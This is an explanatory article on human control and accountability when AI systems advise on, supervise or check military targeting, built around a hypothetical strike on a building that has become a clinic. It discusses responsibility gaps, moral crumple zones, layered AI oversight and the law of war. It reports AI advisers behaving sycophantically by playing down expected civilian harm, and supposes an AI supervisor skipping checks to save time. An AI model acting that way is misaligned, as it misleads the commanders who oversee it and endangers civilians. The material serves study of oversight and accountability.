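# Human control and accountability when AI supervises or advises on the use of weapons

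## The roles AI plays over weapons, and the terms used

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, matching a weapon to it, and judging afterwards whether the attack achieved what the commander wanted. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers, commanders and weapon crews all take part. Computers have helped them for decades, mostly by applying fixed rules, such as a formula that gives an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) traces one of the best known, Project Maven, to 2017, when the US Department of Defense set out to use software to search drone video that analysts had until then watched by eye. By 2019 there were more than four million hours of this video. The Maven Smart System now highlights potential targets for US staffs. *Beyond Targeting*,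 from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the system was key to the fast, sustained targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026.

An AI adviser, such as Maven, recommends targets or courses of action, which a person may accept or reject. Militaries call this an AI decision-support system. An AI supervisor assigns tasks to weapons, such as drones, and monitors how they carry them out. An AI checker reviews a targeting decision, or the evidence behind it, and may object. The operator is whoever made the decision under review, whether a person, a unit or another AI system. One piece of software can fill more than one of these roles.

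In a hypothetical case, analysts identified a building on the edge of a town as a militia's radio workshop three years ago, and it has been on a target list ever since. The militia may have moved out last winter, and a clinic may have moved in. Nobody on the targeting staff knows whether this happened, and the building looks the same from above.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* shows why cases like the workshop are hard. Sensors can usually detect a target's physical features, but in most cases analysts have to infer what it does for the enemy because they can't observe that directly. That function is the whole reason for attacking, since under the doctrine a target matters only so far as it enables something the adversary does.

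### The targeting steps

NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, divides the work into a cycle of six phases, and the US armed forces use much the same scheme. Staffs often return to earlier phases or run several at once, but the workshop would still go through the phases in a rough order.

An attack begins with gathering intelligence from satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and phone locations. An AI adviser sorts this material and marks what looks like a vehicle or an antenna. An AI supervisor could choose which drone watches a town, and for how long. An AI checker could compare the date of the last good image of the target with the date of the planned attack, and object if the image is too old. People decide what to look for and interpret what the software shows them, but they may never see what it left out. BABL AI's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026),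 a post from an AI auditing company, argues that this problem is getting worse because agents built on large language models do some of the interpreting, whereas with older tools a person decided in advance what the system would flag, trust or discard.

The target nomination comes next. It is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a particular person, object or place. An AI adviser can generate nominations by correlation, giving a high score to someone whose movements and contacts resemble those of known suspects. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a US National Security Agency program called Skynet that reportedly scored people in Pakistan this way, using phone records to search for terrorist couriers. An adviser can also reorder an existing list. The workshop would come up this way if militia radio traffic increased in the district and moved its old entry from two-hundredth place to ninth.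 The analyst can ask why, and can nominate something the software left out. Doing so takes some effort, because an adviser that prioritises targets also influences which ones its user looks at, as Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, their comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. At this stage, a checker could object that the workshop's entry rests on a single old report.

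Verification should remove the workshop from the target list. The U.S. Air Force divides verification into vetting and validation. In vetting, the wider intelligence community reviews whether the intelligence and analysis behind a target are sound. In validation, the staff checks whether the target still plays its part in the enemy's system and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war. The staff is supposed to keep checking until the strike or until the target is taken off the list. NATO also requires positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. This covers both location and function, and the workshop easily meets the location requirement.

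An AI checker fits naturally here, since it could compare the old record with recent images and object that ambulances have parked outside for two months. An AI adviser could assemble the same images for an analyst, and an AI supervisor could send a drone to take new ones. The person still has to weigh the objection, and can take the building off the target list or have it entered on the no-strike list of protected places. All of this depends on somebody having collected recent images, because the three-year-old file alone would give the checker no grounds for an objection.

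Then the staff estimates civilian harm, which the military calls collateral damage. This means the deaths, injuries and destruction that the attack might cause unintentionally. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, sketches how an AI adviser would help. The adviser pairs available aircraft with munitions and attaches an estimate to each option. When the target prepares to move, an analyst asks for new options using only the aircraft and munitions already in the area. The adviser offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a revised estimate. The commander and a military lawyer must still weigh the added risk to civilians against the risk of losing the target. But errors from earlier steps carry over into the estimate. If the software has recorded a medical building as a workshop, the estimate includes the neighbours but leaves out the patients. A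 checker could rerun the calculation with other population data and still leave them out.

The commander authorises or cancels the attack, with a legal adviser at hand. An AI adviser may have drafted the options, and an AI checker can make a final objection. How much the commander can do with that objection depends heavily on time, and also on how much other people have already settled. Deliberate targeting deals with targets planned in advance, while dynamic targeting deals with those that turn up too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting, so the approving officer mostly sees finished work. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, published by the Modern War Institute at the West Point military academy, argues that in combat a late human override is the least reliable way to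 fix an algorithm's error. That seems right in the workshop example, because a commander with four minutes to review a tidy folder has little chance of discovering a clinic.

The AI supervisor has its largest role during the strike. It could assign two drones to the workshop, watch their progress, and send a third if one fails. Blanchard and Bruun report experimental programmes that go part of the way towards this by connecting an AI adviser to live fire-control systems, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for its user. An AI checker could compare the approaching drone's camera picture with the file and raise an alert if a red crescent appears on the roof. Under NATO doctrine, those carrying out an attack should cancel or suspend it once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. A person can do that only if the radio link works, a few seconds remain, and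 the system shows the right picture.

In assessment, the last step of the cycle, analysts work out what the attack destroyed and whether to attack again. Under NATO doctrine, they also assess civilian casualties. An AI adviser can compare images from before and after the attack, an AI supervisor can send a drone back to film the site, and an AI checker can test the damage report against other sources. If everyone still believes the target was a workshop, the report will record that a workshop was destroyed. Correcting the file takes a person willing to consider that an apparently successful attack may have been a mistake.

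### Autonomous weapons and the loop

Public debate about AI and war has mostly been about autonomous weapons, which identify and attack targets without further human intervention once a person activates them. They need not contain any AI, and some people count landmines among them. An AI adviser does not fire weapons itself. Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter will attack unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by an AI adviser leads to harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not cover AI advisers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the flawed assumption that advisers leave human judgement intact.

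The human role is commonly described as being "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, matches each phrase to a class of weapon. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the weapon and can halt an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. The American term for the on-the-loop arrangement is "human-supervised", though an AI supervisor would take over some of the monitoring that the term implies a person does.

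These labels describe where a person's decision falls in the sequence, but not what the person knew or whether they could realistically have decided otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) counts "fire and forget" missiles as human in the loop because a person picks the target, although that person may have no say after launch. An officer who approves a strike on the workshop in twenty seconds, using an outdated file, is also in the loop. A naval officer who spends a week studying an empty stretch of sea and then switches on a weapon that needs no further orders is out of the loop, but probably has a better idea of what the weapon will hit than the officer who approved the strike.

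The term that fits a system can also change with how people use it. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which a person decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A heavy workload can have a similar effect to switching modes. Blanchard and Bruun argue that an AI adviser becomes an autonomous weapon in practice if people approve every recommendation because there are too many to examine. US commanders insist on a firm line between AI that supports the process of finding and striking targets and AI that controls it. One of them, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, called this "the critical distinction". The distinction is sound, but which side of it a unit falls on depends on workload and time as well as policy. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary even of the word "support",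 because it implies that the software helps.

### Control and accountability

Control here means the ability to understand what is going to happen and to change it. Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear the consequences. People tend to assume that whoever has one also has the other, and in a well-run staff that is mostly true.

Control and accountability can fall to different people. Suppose the strike goes ahead and the building turns out to have been a clinic. The commander who approved the strike will have to answer for it, though nothing in the folder suggested a clinic and the commander already had another decision to make. An engineer had set the software's threshold for reporting changes around a building too high for a few parked ambulances to register. The engineer had more influence over the outcome than the commander did, but may never be asked about it. Blanchard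 and Bruun call this the problem of many hands. They pair it with the opacity of AI systems, which makes it hard to reconstruct why a recommendation appeared.

Nadibaidze, in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*, uses "human agency" to cover both control and accountability. The term means the capacity to understand and foresee a system's effects, to decide, and to act in a way that keeps somebody responsible. Philosophers use "meaningful human control" for control that involves more than pressing an approval button, and "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for because a machine's behaviour came between people's choices and the result.

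Military policy only partly settles who is accountable when AI advises on the use of weapons. NATO holds people at all levels responsible for complying with the law and wants formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them. If an AI checker raises no objection, however, the record may be ambiguous, because the AI may have found nothing wrong or may have lacked the evidence to find a problem. Published Australian doctrine has yet to set a standard for judging a commander who acts on a recommendation written by AI, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site.

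### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is as good as a person's. Nadibaidze treats them as over-trust and under-trust, and both can do damage in the case of the workshop. An officer who sees the workshop ranked ninth with a high confidence score may show automation bias and approve without opening the images. An officer shows algorithm aversion by dismissing the AI checker's objection that the place looks like a clinic, when the same words from a sergeant would have made the officer stop. The same officer could do both because of confirmation bias, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways also mention. This is the tendency to accept outputs more readily when they fit what one already expects.

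The software's design can reinforce the first tendency. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law site Opinio Juris, notes that developers tune many language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage deference when the job calls for scrutiny. It adds that companies mostly test their models in calm, controlled settings, so these tests reveal little about use by tired staff working under orders and time pressure. An AI checker also creates a temptation to treat a lack of objections as clearance.

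### How a checker comes to share its operator's biases

An AI system that checks another's recommendations is useful to the extent that it can reach a different conclusion. It may lose that independence if developers built both systems on the same underlying model or trained them on the same images. Both might then mistake a clinic's new aerial for a militia antenna, and the checker would not flag the adviser's error.

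It can also adopt the assumptions of the people who run it, since they write its instructions and choose which files it sees. If those instructions wrongly describe the building as a militia site, the checker may carefully verify the coordinates, the munition and the blast radius but never question that description. Language models also tend to give users the answers they want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list this "sycophantic" behaviour among the failures observed in experiments with advanced models, and give the example of a system that plays down expected civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that AI can also reproduce and amplify existing patterns of discrimination, often in ways that are hard to detect. For example, a staff that has long treated one district as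 hostile may give its checker three years of reports that assume the district is hostile.

A shared error is the same mistake made by two reviewers, so that neither objects. It can arise because the two systems are similar or because both rely on the same outdated file, and the remedies differ. Buying the checker from another company that uses a different model may help with the similarity, but it doesn't correct an outdated file that the same staff gives to both systems. New photographs of the building would help with the file, unless both systems misread them in the same way.

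## Philosophical arguments about control and responsibility

In the workshop example, whether it is fair to make the commander answer for hitting a clinic depends on what the commander knew and could have changed. Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge and influence a person needs for this to be fair, and about what follows when nobody had enough of either.

### The responsibility gap

The idea of a responsibility gap began outside the debate about weapons. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the ordinary view that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. For simple machines, the operating instructions show who has that control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is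 responsible. This division breaks down when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted the failure, because the lift had changed its own settings after delivery. In Matthias's view, a proof that the lift works well on average would not help, because it does not guarantee how the lift will behave on a particular morning.

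Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, took the problem into war. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's choices, because they neither predicted nor controlled them.
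3. The commander can't either, because orders influence those choices without settling them.
4. The machine can't, because punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer.
5. So it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Sparrow argues that respect for people killed in war, including enemies, requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Sparrow was writing about future machines, and thought the weapons of 2007 were still comparable to long-range artillery. But a version of the problem also arises when AI only advises and a person makes the final decision. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot whose display marks aircraft as friend or foe. If the AI behind the display misidentifies one, it is unclear that the pilot should be blamed.

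One reply is that commanders routinely accept known risks. An artillery officer knows that some shells land off target, and answers for where they fall. Sparrow responds that smart weapons are meant to choose their own targets, so the comparison with shells gets worse as the weapons get smarter. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, disagree. They argue that handing a dangerous task to something that isn't competent to do it is negligent, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home. Sparrow had used child soldiers as an example of fighters for whom nobody can properly answer. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also rejects the assumption that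 commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm.

This reply is convincing for artillery because the officer knows roughly how far shells stray. The commander in the workshop case is in the same position only if somebody has measured how often the adviser recommends buildings that have changed use. Otherwise, the commander has accepted a risk of unknown size, and much of the responsibility belongs to whoever fielded the software without measuring that risk.

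Simpson and Müller do allow for a smaller gap, in blame. Engineers build a bridge to a required level of reliability, called its tolerance level, and nobody is at fault if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. For some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the standard was met. If a malaria drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000, regulators have to count cases across many patients. Judging an AI adviser would similarly require counting failures across many strikes, which is hard if damage reports record destroyed clinics as workshops.

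People can also take on responsibility in advance. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does the job more safely, but remain responsible for the aircraft. Kahn expects armed forces to write rules assigning responsibility for accidents with autonomous systems, as they do for ships that run aground. Such rules determine who is held responsible, but they are fair only if that person could understand the risk and had some chance to refuse it.

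Responsibility could also be shared among the engineer who set the threshold too high, the staff who left a file untouched for three years and the headquarters that allowed four minutes for the decision. That works well if each of them was careless, but if they all acted reasonably on what they knew, there may be no fault to share.

Finally, responsibility gaps also exist without intelligent machines. In Matthias's example, a technician steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a 20-minute signal delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, and nobody is responsible if the vehicle falls into a hole. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a similar point about soldiers who kill the wrong people by mistake. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, he thinks gaps from autonomous weapons matter only if they are larger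 than the gaps that armies already tolerate. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in every war, but objects to ways of fighting in which this kind of gap is typical. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how common the gaps would be.

Responsibility gaps are probably less common with today's AI advisers than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, because people choose to buy the software, deploy it and act on its output. Wood (2024) says in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* that in almost all cases someone is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy. Language-model agents with memory could make gaps more common. As BABL AI points out, such an agent may treat two apparently identical situations differently because of something it recorded earlier, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether it had better information or made a mistake.

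### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what kind of control would prevent these gaps. They adapt a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this theory to people, software and weapons taken together. They conclude that such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

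Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the claim that a clinic is operating in the building. A method of finding out tracks P if:

- were P true, the method would indicate P; and
- were P false, the method would not indicate P.

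It is not enough for a system to get the right answer once, because it may be relying on something that only happens to accompany that answer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracing requires at least one person, among those who design or use the system, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of how this requirement can go unmet, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

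Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack at the last moment. Meeting the conditions also does not make an attack right, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control and is still guilty. The account does not specify how reliable tracking has to be or whose reasons count, so two people could accept it and still disagree about a particular system.

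The AI adviser in the workshop example fails the tracking condition. It moved the building up the list because militia radio traffic in the district had increased, and it would have done the same if the building had become a clinic. It responds to radio traffic much as the classifier responded to snow. It probably fails the tracing condition too. The engineer knows that a few parked ambulances won't trigger an alert, but expects officers to look at the pictures. The commander expects to be held responsible for the strike, but believes the software reports any important change.

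Suppose the AI supervisor has sent its two drones when a red crescent comes into view on the roof. The commander no longer has a reason to attack, and the supervisor tracks that change only if the drones would turn away or at least wait. If it responds to wind, fuel and lost drones but not to what the building is, it will carry out the attack competently and still fail the tracking condition. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an article from a Canadian peace research group, asks whether control is meaningful when someone supervises a fleet of drones but can't intervene in time. Under the tracing condition, control can be meaningful if whoever wrote the rules for aborting an attack understood what the cameras could recognise and expected to answer for the result. This may be hard to achieve with language-model agents, which BABL AI describes as breaking an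 order into sub-goals and reordering them as circumstances change. An officer who wants the militia's radios silent by noon may not foresee that the supervisor will skip a second look at the roof to save time.

Whether an AI checker helps satisfy the tracking condition depends on when it would stay silent. A checker that verifies only the coordinates and blast radius would flag neither a workshop nor a clinic, so adding it does not help. A checker with last week's images might flag only the clinic. In that case the adviser and checker together could satisfy the condition even though the adviser alone does not, because the condition applies however many layers of software lie between a person and the effect. Tracing then requires somebody to know which sort of checker they have. A commander lacks that understanding if they take silence to mean that there is no clinic, when the engineer knows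 it means only that the numbers match the file.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described almost the reverse of the responsibility gap in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system similarly absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation normally handled, and they received much of the blame for the crash.

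Applied to targeting, the argument starts from an organisation's need for somebody to answer for a wrongful strike. The officer who gave the final approval is the easiest person to identify, but software and earlier decisions largely determined what that officer saw and how long they had to look at it. It follows, on this argument, that a rule requiring human approval can supply someone to blame without giving anyone more control.

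Sparrow had already warned that if an army holds commanding officers responsible for an autonomous weapon, it risks punishing them unfairly for things they could not control. A responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone can therefore occur in the same case, if nobody can fairly be blamed but somebody is blamed anyway.

One objection is that armed forces do this deliberately, and for good reasons. A navy may remove a captain whose ship runs aground while the captain is asleep, because captains who expect to answer for everything tend to train their crews well. But the captain also sets the orders for the night watch and can wake up and change course. A commander who can ask for an AI adviser's error rates, restrict its use and switch it off has comparable authority, but an officer with an unfamiliar system and four minutes per target does not. The kind of responsibility also matters, since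 removing an officer from command takes less proof of personal fault than a criminal conviction. Some officers in this position do deserve the blame, for instance if they had time to open the images and didn't bother.

Organisations also have an incentive to create crumple zones. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system sound safe without explaining what the human does. The paper quotes the researcher Ben Green's warning that requirements for human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm. Its evidence comes from civilian government and business, but a defence ministry could use an approving officer in the same way.

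An AI checker could make the officer's position worse. Suppose it flags 30 nominations a day, mostly for trivial reasons. The officer overrides all the warnings, as most busy people would, but one of them concerned the clinic. The log now shows that a human ignored a warning from the software, but not that the warning looked like the other 29.

### Options the commander never sees

An adviser may also remove control before the commander has anything to decide. This argument doesn't depend on the commander being hurried or too trusting:

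1. To control a decision, a person has to be able to consider the options and evidence that matter.
2. The adviser selects which options and evidence reach the commander.
3. The commander can't weigh an option that never appears, and may not know that it is missing.
4. So the adviser can settle the outcome even though the commander is free to approve or reject whatever it presents.

Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes a version of this argument in *The Triage Trap*. In the triage trap, the system shows the commander one target after filtering out the others. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. Talbert considers the Patriot crews' shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 closer to automation bias, because the crews could see the evidence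 that contradicted the system.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing the officer with somebody who weighs everything on the screen perfectly. If the mistake disappears, the cause was automation bias, and if it remains, the cause was what the screen left out. Suppose the adviser offers to attack the workshop with either a small bomb or a large one. A perfectly careful officer would choose the small bomb and still hit the clinic, because the adviser never listed the option that mattered, which was to wait a day and photograph the building.

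The philosopher Jovana Davidovic, who wrote the BABL AI post, compares the adviser to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith, and the explanation is mainly what the officer left out. Davidovic argues that human judgement must at least be part of the explanation of why a target was hit, and she thinks approving an AI agent's selection fails that test.

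Human staffs also filter information, and commanders have always chosen from options that others prepared. A commander can also refuse any strike, which is a considerable power when the alternative is killing people. Both points weaken the argument. If the commander chose the filtering rules and knows what they exclude, the short list is partly the commander's own work. The argument is stronger when the software selects relevant information case by case, because the commander then has no fixed rule to examine. The commander also needs a reason to refuse a strike, and the software may have left out the information that would provide one.

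Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitoring hotel cameras missed a role-player who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted better matches elsewhere. An analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person's walk only after another sensor suggested that they had left. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how information that the AI system had not filtered might reveal such an error.

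The remedies differ accordingly. Against automation bias, Talbert suggests hiding the system's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, and making a target as easy to question as to approve. Neither measure would have revealed the clinic, so Talbert also wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. A checker could help if its task included looking for missing options, but one that reviews only the finished recommendation would miss the same options as the commander.

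### Who oversees the AI overseer?

Using an AI checker to watch an AI adviser raises the question of who watches the checker. The academic paper behind Davidovic's BABL AI post takes this up when it considers whether human monitoring could rescue human judgement. Language-model agents process too much, too fast and too unpredictably for people to follow, she argues, so any monitoring would have to go through another AI tool that does some interpreting itself. The shorter post calls the result "Humans overseeing agents overseeing agents." As an argument, it looks like this:

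1. People can't follow what the adviser does well enough to oversee it directly.
2. They therefore need a checker to oversee it for them.
3. The checker also interprets large amounts of material in ways that people can't follow.
4. So people can't oversee the checker directly either, and adding it has moved the problem up a level.

Davidovic leaves open whether such an arrangement might be good enough. Her main worry is that it changes the human's job. The people at the top would judge whether one piece of software is supervising another properly, rather than whether a building is a clinic. The new job takes different training and leaves them further from the facts.

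The case for layered review starts by questioning the third premise. Checking is often much easier than searching. An adviser may have to sift thousands of buildings and intercepted calls, while a checker may only need to find out whether anyone has photographed a particular building in the past two weeks. A person can understand that question, test the software that answers it, and look at the photograph. The regress stops at the first layer simple enough for people to understand. Davidovic's own recommendations are consistent with this argument, since they include guardrails and parts of the system that no language model interprets. One example would be a fixed rule that blocks any strike based on images more than 14 days old, which would sometimes block a lawful attack but for a reason everyone would know.

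A checker can also reduce how much people have to examine. Matthias argued that human supervision becomes impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast. Nobody can review 2,000 rankings an hour, but an officer may be able to investigate five well-founded objections a day. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. On this view, a commander who can't explain the adviser's rankings could still control whether the unit attacks clinics. In the paper's terms, that requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The checker would need images that the adviser's file doesn't determine, and either the power to stop a strike or a person with time to stop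 it.

How much this achieves depends on why one wants human judgement. Davidovic lists safety, responsibility, human dignity and institutional stability among the reasons people give. A checker that catches half of the misidentified clinics improves safety even if nobody understands how it works, though the benefit shrinks if it tends to miss the same clinics as the adviser. It does much less for someone who believes that a human should personally consider each decision to kill. How much it helps with responsibility depends on whether anyone knows what it misses. Staff could find out by regularly giving it files in which a known clinic is labelled as a workshop and counting how often it flags the error. An officer who has seen the results and can suspend the system if they are poor comes close to meeting the tracing condition, without having to follow every step the software takes.

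## What the law of war asks of people who rely on AI

Lawyers examining the strike that destroyed the clinic ask what the rules required of the people who planned and approved it, given what they could have known at the time, and what a court or inquiry could later prove about them. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate, philosophical question. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly covers wars between states. Switzerland is the depositary, and its foreign ministry, the FDFA, publishes the text. The treaty's drafters wrote it for human staffs, so lawyers have to work out how it applies when an AI adviser or an AI checker does part of the staff's work.

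### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rule of distinction, in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working militia radio workshop probably meets both conditions. If the militia moved out last winter and a clinic moved in, the building now meets neither, even if it has been on a target list for three years. As a medical facility, it also has special protection.

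Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those that use a method that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. A critic could argue that attacking the targets an AI adviser lists is such a method if the adviser is inaccurate enough, but the treaty sets no error rate for deciding this.

The rule of proportionality, also in Article 51, applies when an attack on a real military objective would harm civilians nearby. The attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The harm and the advantage are both forecasts, so whether a commander broke the rule depends on what the commander could reasonably expect, rather than on how many people died. In the workshop case, the rule protects the neighbours but not the patients, because the estimate of civilian harm leaves the patients out.

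The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI advisers may reduce this judgement to arithmetic. Armed forces were already moving that way with casualty models, blast-radius calculations and the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a preset threshold for the number of civilian deaths expected from a strike. Dorsey worries that AI will entrench this habit by applying it faster and to many more strikes. A commander is still better off with an estimate of 12 deaths than with no estimate, but it would be a legal mistake to approve the strike because 12 is below the threshold, without asking whether this target justifies 12 deaths.

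Article 57, on precautions, requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. It places further duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which seems to include the planners who put the target folder together as well as the commander who signs it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack that would be disproportionate. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, which is difficult if the AI adviser lists only one. An attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The article does not specify who must stop it, so the duty plausibly extends to anyone who can, including a person watching an AI supervisor's drones.

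### States outside the treaty

The Protocol has 175 parties. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but have not ratified it, and Israel and India never signed. It also does not cover most fighting between a state and a militia, which probably includes the workshop strike. In these cases, targeting rules come mainly from customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law. A committee of the ILA American Branch (2016), part of an international association of lawyers, concluded that all states widely apply the Protocol's targeting rules as custom, even in internal wars, although experts debate the scope of some definitions. The online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also describes parallel customary rules for wars between states and internal wars.

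Lawyers often look these rules up in a study of customary law that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2005. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, cites Rule 15 of the study for the duty to take precautions. The study isn't itself binding, but *Assessing the authority of the ICRC Customary IHL Study* (2022), which analysed how governments, courts and others cite it, found that they increasingly treat it as highly authoritative.

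Customary law is less settled on cases of doubt. Under Article 52, if there is doubt, a building normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is presumed not to be in use for military action. The United States long maintained that the law required no presumption of civilian status. According to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on West Point's military-law blog Articles of War, the Pentagon reversed that position when it revised its Law of War Manual that year.

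### Verifying a target that an AI adviser has named

How much checking the law requires depends largely on the word "feasible". The Protocol doesn't define it, but several states declared when they joined that it means whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. The US Department of Defense said something similar when it announced its 2023 revision. It said commanders may act quickly, even in intense fighting, on a good-faith assessment of the information available at the time. Lawyers commonly ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information and time. The Protocol doesn't set a minimum number of sources to check or a minimum time to spend checking them.

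Suppose the AI adviser nominates the workshop with a high confidence score and the AI checker raises no objection. The commander should first find out what evidence supports the nomination. Here it is radio traffic across the district and a three-year-old report, neither of which shows what is in the building today. The commander then needs to know what the checker examined. The lack of an objection is useful evidence only if the checker had information beyond the same file, such as last week's photographs of the entrance, and has been tested on whether it can recognise a clinic.

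After that, the commander has to consider what else the staff could find out before the strike. Because the building can't move, the staff probably has time to send a drone or contact somebody who knows the town, unless the militia is about to direct an attack from it. If those steps are practicable, Article 57 requires them. They may not be practicable when the target is a rocket launcher that will move in five minutes. A staff that has nominated too many targets to check is in a weaker legal position than one facing the launcher, because it could have chosen a slower pace.

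If a reasonable commander would still be in doubt, the presumption of civilian use applies. A high score and no objection from the checker make it less likely that anyone will feel doubt, but doubt that the commander should have felt can also count legally. The age of the report would be a good reason for doubt.

The Cove describes a hypothetical case with much less time, in which an Australian commander has 90 seconds to decide whether to follow a recommendation from an ally's AI adviser, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. It suggests that the legal officer ask whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI", and that a second person approve strikes above a set level of risk to civilians. The first suggestion is stricter than Article 57, which doesn't exclude evidence from machines, but it would be useful when the adviser and the checker rely on the same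 file.

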